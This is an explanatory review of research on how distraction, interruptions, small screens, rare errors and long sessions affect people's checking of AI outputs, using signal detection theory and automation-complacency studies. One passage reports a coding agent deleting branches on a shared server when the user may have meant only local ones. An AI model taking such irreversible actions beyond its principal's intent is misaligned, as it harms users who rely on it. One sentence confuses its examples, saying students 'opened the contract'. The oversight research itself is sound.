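# How phones, interruptions and divided attention affect people's checking of AI outputs

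## What does checking an AI output require, and how can context interfere?

Checking an AI output means judging whether the output, or an action the AI system proposes, is right, and acting on that judgement. People do this when they read a chatbot's answer before relying on it, look over a machine-written draft, or approve a step that software is about to take. Many do it during a meeting, while messages keep arriving, or under a deadline. For decades, researchers have studied people who supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industry. They have paid far less attention to how people check the output of generative AI, and *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that little is known about why and how everyday users do so.

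Suppose a manager at a small engineering firm is in a budget meeting when a phone notification arrives. The firm's AI system has drafted a customer invoice for 60 hours at £80 an hour, £4,800 in total, which the manager can send with one tap. The arithmetic and the customer's name are right, and the layout looks like that of every other invoice. But the customer signed a new contract in the spring and the rate is now £85, so the invoice should come to £5,100. Nothing on the phone's screen shows this, so the manager would have to open the contract to find out.

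### The steps of a check

A full check of that invoice has six steps. The manager has to remember to check it, rather than just clear the notification, and then read the customer, hours, rate and total. Next, the manager has to find evidence outside the invoice, here the contract and the timesheets, and compare it with the invoice, holding one figure in mind while looking for the other. The manager then has to decide whether to send the invoice, reject it or ask someone, and finally correct any errors. If the manager spots the wrong rate but sends the invoice anyway because the phone app has no edit button, the customer is still billed at the wrong rate.

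*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) similarly describes verification as pausing before endorsing an output, checking external sources, considering evidence against it, and revisiting the conclusion as new information comes in. For people whose job is to oversee AI systems, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They say monitoring depends on a telling cue being available and on the person noticing it and interpreting it correctly. In the invoice case, the cue is unavailable because the £85 is in a document that the phone does not display. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority and skill to act, and some workable action has to exist.

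The steps run in series, so a lapse at any one can make the whole check fail. If each of six steps goes right 95% of the time, and lapses at different steps are independent, the whole check goes right about 74% of the time. Small disturbances at several steps can therefore do as much harm as a large disturbance at one step.

### Where context can interfere

Context means the circumstances in which a person checks an output: the device, competing tasks, interruptions, the time available and the number of checks the person has already made. The table pairs five such circumstances with the steps they seem most likely to disturb. These pairings are predictions based on the structure of the task, and experiments are needed to determine which are correct and how large the effects are.

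| Circumstance | Steps most exposed | What could happen to the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Second task | Remembering, comparing | The discussion in the meeting pushes the rate out of the manager's mind before the contract is open |
| Interruption | Remembering, finding evidence, comparing | A colleague asks a question halfway through; afterwards the manager believes the rate is already settled |
| Small screen | Reading, finding evidence, correcting | Invoice and contract do not fit side by side, and editing is awkward |
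| Time limit | Finding evidence, deciding | The invoice must go out by five o'clock, and opening the contract is the easiest step to drop |
| Long run of checks | Remembering, reading, deciding | This is the fortieth invoice of the day, the other 39 were fine, and it gets a glance |

In ordinary life, small screens, second tasks and interruptions occur together. Someone checking an AI output on a phone in a meeting is likely to face all three, so finding that people miss more errors on phones would not by itself show that the screen was the cause.

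Divided attention means sharing limited attention between two or more tasks during the same period, as when the manager half-listens to the budget discussion while reading the invoice. An interruption makes a person suspend one task for another and return to it later. If the manager puts the phone down to answer a question and picks it up ten minutes later, they may then give the invoice full attention but still make a mistake because they misremember how much they had checked. Mental load is how much of a person's attention and working memory (the small store that holds information in mind from moment to moment) is already in use. A second task raises it, but so does a complicated invoice, even if the manager reads it in a silent room.

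### Complacency, bias and fatigue

Automation researchers have named several ways that checking fails. One is automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. For example, suppose the firm's software also pays small supplier bills without asking and lists them in a log. It gets one payment in fifty wrong, which is often enough to justify checking the log weekly, but in a busy month the manager opens it only once.

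Automation bias is following automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so repeating the automation's errors. For example, a manager might read a drafted invoice carefully but, seeing a green tick and the words "rate verified", not open the contract to check the rate. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes a definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automation raised no alarm. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes this bias in medicine, where the clinician accepts the system's guidance and stops looking for confirmation.

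So the complacent manager checks too seldom, while the biased manager looks at the output and treats it as a substitute for the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Researchers also disagree about when to call someone complacent. Some infer complacency only when an error has got through. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find this somewhat circular because it defines the behaviour partly by its assumed result. They point to the alternative of comparing how often a person monitors the system with how often would be optimal. By that standard, a person who rarely checks a nearly flawless system is behaving sensibly, even if the system later fails. If someone checks as often as the failure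 rate warrants and still misses an error, the cause is something other than complacency.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare events over a long period of watching, such as a long run of checks. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and it could occur even in the first ten minutes. If AI systems make fewer mistakes, people might therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

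AI agents carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, and a permission prompt asks a person to approve an agent's next action before it happens. Approval fatigue is the loss of care in reviewing these prompts as they accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval by default before it runs commands or modifies files, and that after many clicks people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In one case it describes, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete the ones that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. The command itself contained no mistake that a reader could spot. Checking it required comparing it with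 what the user had meant before it ran, because the deletion was irreversible.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A distracted person may catch fewer errors because they have become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or because they accept outputs more readily in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for human oversight of AI, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model checking tasks in tests of how well people work with an AI assistant.

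The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the checker. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look odd. On a graph of suspicion, correct outputs form one bell curve and wrong outputs form another further to the right. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The acceptance threshold, written c, is how much suspicion the checker needs before rejecting an output, so a more trusting checker has a higher threshold. The threshold is zero, or neutral, where the curves cross.

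Neither quantity is visible directly, but two countable proportions give both. The detection rate, H, is the share of actual errors that the checker catches. A false alarm is a correct output that the checker rejects, and F is the share of correct outputs that meet this fate. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

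The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The same relations run backwards, with Φ as the reverse of z:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

An attentive checker with a sensitivity of 2.0 and a neutral threshold catches Φ(1) = 84% of errors and rejects Φ(−1) = 16% of correct outputs. If only the threshold changes, rising by 1.0, the checker catches Φ(0) = 50% of errors and rejects Φ(−2) ≈ 2% of correct outputs. If instead sensitivity halves to 1.0 and the threshold stays neutral, the checker catches Φ(0.5) = 69% of errors and rejects Φ(−0.5) = 31% of correct outputs.

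Applied to 1,000 invoices of which 50 are wrong, the numbers come out like this:

| Checker | d′ | c | Wrong invoices caught (of 50) | Correct invoices rejected (of 950) | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 2.0 | 0 | 42 | 151 | 84% |
| Higher threshold | 2.0 | 1.0 | 25 | 22 | 95% |
| Lower sensitivity | 1.0 | 0 | 35 | 293 | 69% |

The last column can mislead. The checker with the raised threshold misses half the errors but still makes the most right decisions, because most invoices are correct. Someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would also score 95%. A high threshold may still be sensible where a needless rejection is expensive and an error is cheap to fix later.

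The two kinds of decline need different remedies. A checker whose threshold has risen can still tell good outputs from bad as well as before, but needs a reason to act on weaker suspicion, such as a reminder of an error's consequences or an easier way to reject. Returning the threshold to neutral restores the original 84% and 16%. The same encouragement works poorly for a checker whose sensitivity has halved. To catch 84% of errors again, that person would have to lower the threshold to −0.5, and would then reject half of all correct outputs. That checker needs a clearer difference between right and wrong, which could come from having the contract beside the invoice or from ending the meeting. Better evidence is in turn a weak remedy for a raised threshold. With c stuck at 1.0, sensitivity would have to reach 4.0 before detection returned to 84%. As Peh and colleagues observe, knowing that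 models hallucinate, or make things up, is different from catching a hallucination in one's own work under time pressure. A general warning about AI may well lower a checker's threshold, but it doesn't make errors easier to distinguish from correct outputs.

Specialists can disagree about why detection declines over time. Stanislaw and Todorov write that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has moved. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, on pilots who monitor automated systems, describes the effect of time on watch as a reduced ability to discriminate rare signals, which would be a loss of sensitivity.

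A detection rate alone is not enough to answer such a question. The checker with a sensitivity of 2.0 and a threshold of 1.0 catches 50% of errors and rejects 2% of correct outputs. A checker with a sensitivity of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.5 also catches 50% of errors, but rejects 16% of correct outputs. Someone who tosses a coin over every invoice catches half the errors too, and rejects half the correct outputs. Only the false alarms distinguish these three, so a test of checking has to include correct outputs as well as wrong ones. If it contained only errors, someone who rejected everything would get full marks. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake.

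The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal width is often doubtful and cannot be tested with plain accept-or-reject answers, although it can be tested with graded confidence ratings. Rates of 0% or 100%, which are likely when a test contains few errors, have no finite z. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each of the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to each of the numbers of wrong and correct outputs. Someone must also have decided which outputs are wrong. This is easy for a contract rate, but Langer and colleagues point out that identifying an unfair output requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

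Skipped checks are harder to handle because the theory assumes that the person examines every output. If the attentive checker, still with a sensitivity of 2.0 and a neutral threshold, approves every second invoice unread, detection halves to 42% and false alarms to 8%. The formulas then give a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a threshold of about 0.8, as if the person had become less discerning and more trusting, although only the first step, remembering to check, has failed. To identify skipped checks, an investigator needs a record of what the person opened and for how long.

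## How many AI errors do people miss when nothing distracts them?

To measure how a phone or an interruption affects people's checking, researchers need to know how many errors people miss without one. Five recent studies help set that baseline for AI outputs. None added a second task or an interruption, but some participants worked online at home and may have been distracted.

### Overseeing a coding agent

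Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to build six small functions with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. Each function had to pass a set of automatic tests before they could hand it over, and participants were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality. Two functions were correct, two were visibly broken and failed the tests, and two had a "silent defect", meaning that they passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements.

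Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. One function was supposed to merge overlapping class times but also merged classes that ran back to back, and 11 of 12 people let it through. Another ignored refunds when adding up members' bills, and only 3 of 12 missed that. Self-rated beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

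Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, and effective oversight is whether they resolve the defect. The three diverged in the study. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on every task, while the share of defects resolved ranged from 8% to 75%. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who caught one silent defect and missed the other generally said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

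Nor were the participants idle. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory tests. The 43 failures break down like this:

| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
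| Recognised the defect and did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect. In the billing function, that evidence was a charge and an equal refund for the same member, which should total zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work would not necessarily reveal the problem.

The 39% may overstate how well people do when they have no reason to expect errors. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Seeing an obvious failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly broken function, but 1 of 11 when a correct function came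 in between. Only six people were in that last group, so the contrast is suggestive at most. On the other hand, the 39% may understate how well people do when more is at stake, since one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Dissanayake and colleagues also don't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so the results can't separate people's ability to detect defects from their readiness to suspect them.

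### Checking a figure against its source

In the invoice example, the contract was out of sight. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested an easier task, with the claim and the evidence on the same screen. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote these figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistake language models had made on the same material. They scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

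Participants caught 82% of errors that garbled the figure itself, such as swapped digits. They caught about 77% of errors that used a figure from the wrong year or emissions category in the table, and 31% of errors that required applying the rules printed at the bottom of the screen to spot. The unweighted average across the four error types (counting wrong year and wrong category separately) is about 67%.

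They also rejected many correct figures. For one table, only 21% accepted the right answer, because recognising it required knowing two different ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Overall, people made the right decision about two-thirds of the time. If they caught 67% of errors and accepted 67% of correct figures, which is consistent with these numbers, their sensitivity was about 0.9, compared with 2.0 for the attentive manager in the invoice example. The estimate is rough and combines easy and very hard tables, but it suggests that ordinary attentive checkers can be much worse than that manager at telling errors from correct figures.

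Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged a figure as wrong, and they flagged fewer figures than those who only had to flag. In the journal version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck and colleagues stress that this group also accepted more wrong figures. But the group rejected fewer correct ones too, and its overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66%. The extra work of typing seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures, with no sign that it made them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless correction.

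A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants did not measurably improve accuracy. It may have been too small or too unlikely to motivate anyone, or, as Beck and colleagues suggest, people may already have been doing their best. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong also made no measurable difference. The procedure they describe gave participants no feedback on those three tables, so anyone who accepted the wrong figures without noticing would have learned nothing about the AI. People who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey.

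### Opening the sources

Chatbots often give references that users can check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to question nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of their answers, without mentioning the references. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample was very small, and someone who already knows the answer can reasonably leave a reference unopened. The study measured how often students looked for evidence, so it doesn't show what share of errors they detected.

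A larger experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded both participants' searches and the outcomes. It gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already shown for each, and three of those answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

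Most people either visited at least one ordinary website for all six questions (82 people) or never visited any (63). Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. People were as likely to check the chatbot's correct answers as its wrong ones.

Visiting ordinary websites did not predict accuracy either, probably partly because of how the questions were chosen. Yazan and colleagues looked for topics on which sources conflict, and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many sources name elephants, from a better-known 2006 study. A person could open a page, find the chatbot's error repeated there and feel reassured. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but a given person did no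 better on the questions where they consulted them more, so the difference may come from the kind of person who consults other tools.

Half the participants used a chatbot with a warm, enthusiastic manner. Their odds of agreeing with its wrong answers were roughly double those of the other participants, although the chatbot's manner did not affect how often people checked. All these figures come from a fairly diligent group, because Yazan and colleagues had removed people who rushed through and agreed with the chatbot every time, and many others had dropped out when asked to install the extension.

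Asking a chatbot about its answer is a poor substitute for checking another source. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's help with three tasks, including summarising an article and planning a trip to Copenhagen, and instructed the chatbot to defend the errors if challenged. Some of the 77 participants hesitated and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted the error. Those who kept fewer errors tended to read the task closely before turning to the chatbot and to edit what they pasted. Participants had 15 minutes per task, so they were under some time pressure.

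### When errors are rare

Errors were common in all three experiments with a known error rate. Four of the six coding functions were faulty, as were four of the seven scored emissions figures and half of the chatbot answers. A useful AI system should be wrong much less often than that. The best evidence on how rarity affects checking comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in an image, so applying it to AI outputs is an inference.

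In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search displays for a target and report whether it was there, and they varied the share of displays that contained one. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. If sensitivity stayed the same, the drop from 93% to 70% detection corresponds to a rise of about 0.95 in the threshold, close to the rise of 1.0 in the invoice example.

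Later experiments have found the effect in many settings. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers missed 40% or more of targets in some studies where at most a tenth of images contained one. Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking out for hazards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) extended the research to moving displays that people monitor continuously, in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner, but this does not fit continuous monitoring, which has no separate searches to give up.

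In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The study behind these numbers, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, falling by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared. The game had 78 forbidden items, so a player could encounter forbidden items regularly and still miss a particular one. Someone who often corrects an AI system's spelling might likewise be unprepared for a rare invented reference.

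Most researchers attribute the effect to a change of threshold. As targets become rarer, people demand more evidence before reporting one, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe this as a consistent finding in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis covering 29 publications. They also report that in several experiments, the threshold rose only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without such feedback, rare road hazards and rare abnormal blood cells did not produce the usual shift, and in some sorting tasks people became more willing to report the rare category. Someone who approves AI drafts may wait weeks to learn that one was wrong, or never find out, so the 2005 figures may overstate the effect for that person. Nobody has yet settled this with AI outputs.

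People may also miss some errors because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of displays. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets. If that holds for AI outputs, people would still get distracted without phones or colleagues in the room, because a long series of correct outputs leaves them free to think about something else.

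A more accurate AI system can still let fewer errors through, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose a person checks 1,000 outputs and misses errors at the rates from 2005. If half of the outputs are wrong, the person misses 35 of 500 errors. If 1% are wrong, the person misses 3 of 10. The system's error rate falls fiftyfold, but the number of errors that reach the customer falls only about twelvefold. A company that assumed its reviewers would still catch 93% of errors would expect fewer than one of the 10 to get through.

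### When the watch is long

In a classic experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and respond to its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

The double jump in Mackworth's clock test lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that such brief signals were typical of older vigilance experiments, while a radiologist's image stays up until the radiologist moves on. A drafted invoice stays up too, so a checker whose attention has lapsed can look again. Watching an agent's actions scroll past is more like Mackworth's test, because an action can disappear before the checker notices it.

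The AI experiments were too short to show much of a decline over time. Coding participants got better over their six tasks. In the chatbot experiment, people sent the chatbot fewer messages in later questions but opened outside sources just as often. We can't infer much from either result about how carefully people check after dozens of invoices or permission prompts from an agent. Anthropic has reported that people pay less attention to permission prompts as they approve more of them.

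### How much failure is left

In the experiments with the least distraction, people still missed about a fifth of AI errors when the error was a garbled figure beside its source. They missed about two-thirds when they had to apply a rule, and more than nine in ten cases of the hardest coding defect. Real reviewers could do better than these volunteers because many know their subject and have more at stake, or worse because they see fewer errors and nobody has told them that the AI's work is being tested.

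Miss rates vary so widely that no single rate can serve as the baseline for every kind of checking. An experiment on distraction needs an undistracted group checking the same outputs, and errors that this group usually catches. If Dissanayake and colleagues had added a ringing phone to the task with the back-to-back classes, they could hardly have measured its effect, because only one person in twelve found the defect without the phone.

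## Does a second task make people miss the failures of automation they supervise?

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied failures that people usually catch when they have nothing else to do. They asked 40 people to run a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Some only watched an automated system, while others also did two other jobs. Much of the later research on complacency builds on this experiment. Its participants watched gauges, and most of the other evidence on the question comes from control rooms, cockpits and cars, so applying this evidence to generative AI's drafts and answers is an inference.

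### Watching the gauges

The full version of the simulation put three tasks on one screen. In the tracking task, participants used a joystick to keep a circle in the middle of a window. In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to hold two tanks at a set level. In the third task, they watched four temperature and pressure gauges. Each pointer normally hovered near the centre of its scale, and a shift away from the centre counted as a malfunction.

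Software monitored the gauges. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 people did all three tasks for twelve ten-minute blocks, each with 16 malfunctions. For some people, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of this group, and 9 for the other half. For everyone else, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected people to make up their minds early about software with constant reliability and then stop questioning it. They expected software with changing reliability to hold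 people's attention for longer.

The two groups started at similar levels but differed widely within about 20 minutes. The table adds two comparisons. In one, participants watched the gauges themselves, without software, while tracking and managing fuel. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that they caught over 70% of malfunctions. In the other, participants supervised the software and had no other task.

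| Who handled the gauges | Other tasks | Failures that participants caught |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Tracking and fuel | Over 70% |
| Software, constant reliability | Tracking and fuel | About a third |
| Software, varying reliability | Tracking and fuel | Over 80% after the first 40 minutes |
| Software, constant or varying reliability | None | Very high, with no difference between the two |

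People detected far fewer automation failures when they had other work to do and the software behaved the same way throughout. Neither the two extra tasks nor the automation caused this drop alone.

Each malfunction stayed on the screen for ten seconds, so the number a person caught depended heavily on how often they looked. Someone who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds, and always recognises a shifted pointer, would catch a third of the failures. To catch 80%, they would have to look every 12 or 13 seconds. Real glances are less regular than this, but a modest change in how often people look can still greatly change how many failures they catch.

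The participants who caught over 80% of failures did just as well at tracking and fuel management as the others. Those two tasks therefore probably left the participants whose automation had constant reliability some attention for the gauges too.

The low detection rates were not a sensible response to good software either. People whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block had plenty of reason to watch it closely, yet they did no better than people whose software missed two. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, participants whose software had been constantly reliable improved but did not catch up with the rest.

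The instructions weaken the comparison between doing three tasks and doing one. Before the main sessions, the researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges would be automated, although they added that the software was imperfect and needed supervision. Participants may therefore have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. This can't explain the difference between the constant-reliability and varying-reliability groups, since both heard the same instructions. In many real jobs, too, an employer introduces automation so that staff can concentrate on something else.

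### What later experiments changed

Other studies cast doubt on the claim that the level of reliability makes no difference. Merritt and colleagues cite a follow-up in which people caught more failures when the software was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Automated decision aids* describes a similar pattern in a task where people looked for aircraft on conflicting paths. People with an automated aid were more accurate than people without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. An aid that was right 95% of the time swayed their choices more than one that was right 75% of the time. The earlier experiment could easily have missed such a difference because it had only 24 people, spread over several groups.

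An earlier air traffic control simulation, however, found that computer aiding did not make people measurably worse at spotting the conflicts the computer missed. Participants were mainly monitoring, so the result fits the gauge experiment, where the detection rate was high when people had no other work.

Automation also helps people with the tasks they still do by hand. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time. People watched the gauges more accurately while software did the tracking, although this benefit faded with practice. The researchers also programmed occasional small oddities into the automation, such as letting the circle drift. Participants later reported noticing half of these oddities in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and a quarter in fuel management. Each figure comes from only six people,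 and some of them may have noticed an oddity but forgotten it before anyone asked. Still, the results fairly illustrate how automation can improve people's manual work while leaving them only partly aware of what happens in the automated task.

Merritt and colleagues cite two attempts to eliminate complacency by putting the automated task in the centre of the screen, and both failed. This suggests that people didn't neglect the gauges just because they were off to one side. Where people direct their attention seems to matter more than the display's position.

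### Looking without seeing

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that complacency results from how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks tends to favour the ones that will not get done otherwise, and the automated task gets whatever attention is left. On this account, automation bias arises in much the same way, because a person with a decision aid gives less attention to the raw evidence once the aid has supplied an answer. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

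If the account is right, people who miss failures will have looked less at the evidence. Merritt and colleagues cite several eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation failures spent less time looking at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process.

The results of *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) are harder to reconcile with the other findings. The researchers put engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could accept or verify. For most faults, verifying it meant clicking on two to four readings, each of which appeared for ten seconds. The students also had other tasks to do at the same time, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. The program logged every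 click, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened, but not where the student was looking.

After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. A further 14 students diagnosed the same fault without an aid, while doing the same side jobs, and 13 got it right. As with the gauges, people could do the work and the side jobs together, but did worse when part of the work was automated. Manzey and colleagues had no group without side jobs, so the experiment can't show how much those jobs contributed to the errors.

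Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer on the contradictory readings than on earlier ones, while students who missed it moved on at their usual pace, as if the readings had been normal.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, five of them after opening all the readings they needed to check it. Four of those five could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway,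 and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing", and they cite a flight simulator study in which pilots looked straight at an indicator of the autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong. The attentional account can explain these cases if attention means both looking at something and taking it in. But that would make the account impossible to refute, because any error made with the evidence in view would count as inattention. The timing and recall results reduce this problem by measuring attention separately from the error, but they don't remove it. A student who glimpsed the low reading and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis would give the same answer as one who never took it in, and the second experiment had only four such students.

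Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened the contract, so a log of whether reviewers opened it would not have flagged them. Auditors of human oversight would learn more from how long reviewers spent on the contract and whether they slowed down when it did not match the invoice.

Seeing the aid fail helped more than Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about training would suggest. In the second experiment, half of the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Two of those 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had only seen it succeed. Trust recovered slowly over the next 20 or so correct diagnoses, but the students followed over that longer run kept checking carefully. The session lasted about two hours, though, and a reviewer who saw one bad output months ago may well have become less careful since.

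### Too little to do

In the gauge experiment, people supervised software very well when they had no other task, but they had something to catch every few minutes. When little happens, people may distract themselves, so an employer can't count on keeping them attentive just by taking away the second task.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, found that people's minds wandered more often later in a session of supervising automation. Sixteen volunteers supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, and pressed a button if it chose a path that would lead to a collision. About every two minutes, they answered a question on a second screen about what they had been thinking. In the first ten minutes of a 50-minute session, 30% of answers described thoughts unrelated to the task, such as a memory or the last meal. In the last ten minutes,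 47% did.

Gouraud and colleagues expected people's minds to wander more when the autopilot was more reliable, because people would feel safer. Each volunteer supervised it on two different days. It chose wrongly at 40% of the groups of obstacles on one day and at 7% on the other. Volunteers trusted the less reliable autopilot less, but their minds wandered about as often. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference, but the result goes against the idea that people's minds wander mainly because they have decided the system is safe.

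When their minds wandered, volunteers rated the task as less demanding and their pupils were smaller, both signs of reduced effort. This happened even when they were thinking about something related to the task, such as their own performance. These measures show that people had partly disengaged, but not how many collisions mind wandering causes.

Professional pilots' minds also wander when they supervise automation. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes an experiment by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in which pilots flew simulated landing approaches. The pilots were more likely to think about unrelated matters under higher levels of automation, when they had no need to interact with the system. They often did this instead of using the free time to plan the next part of the flight.

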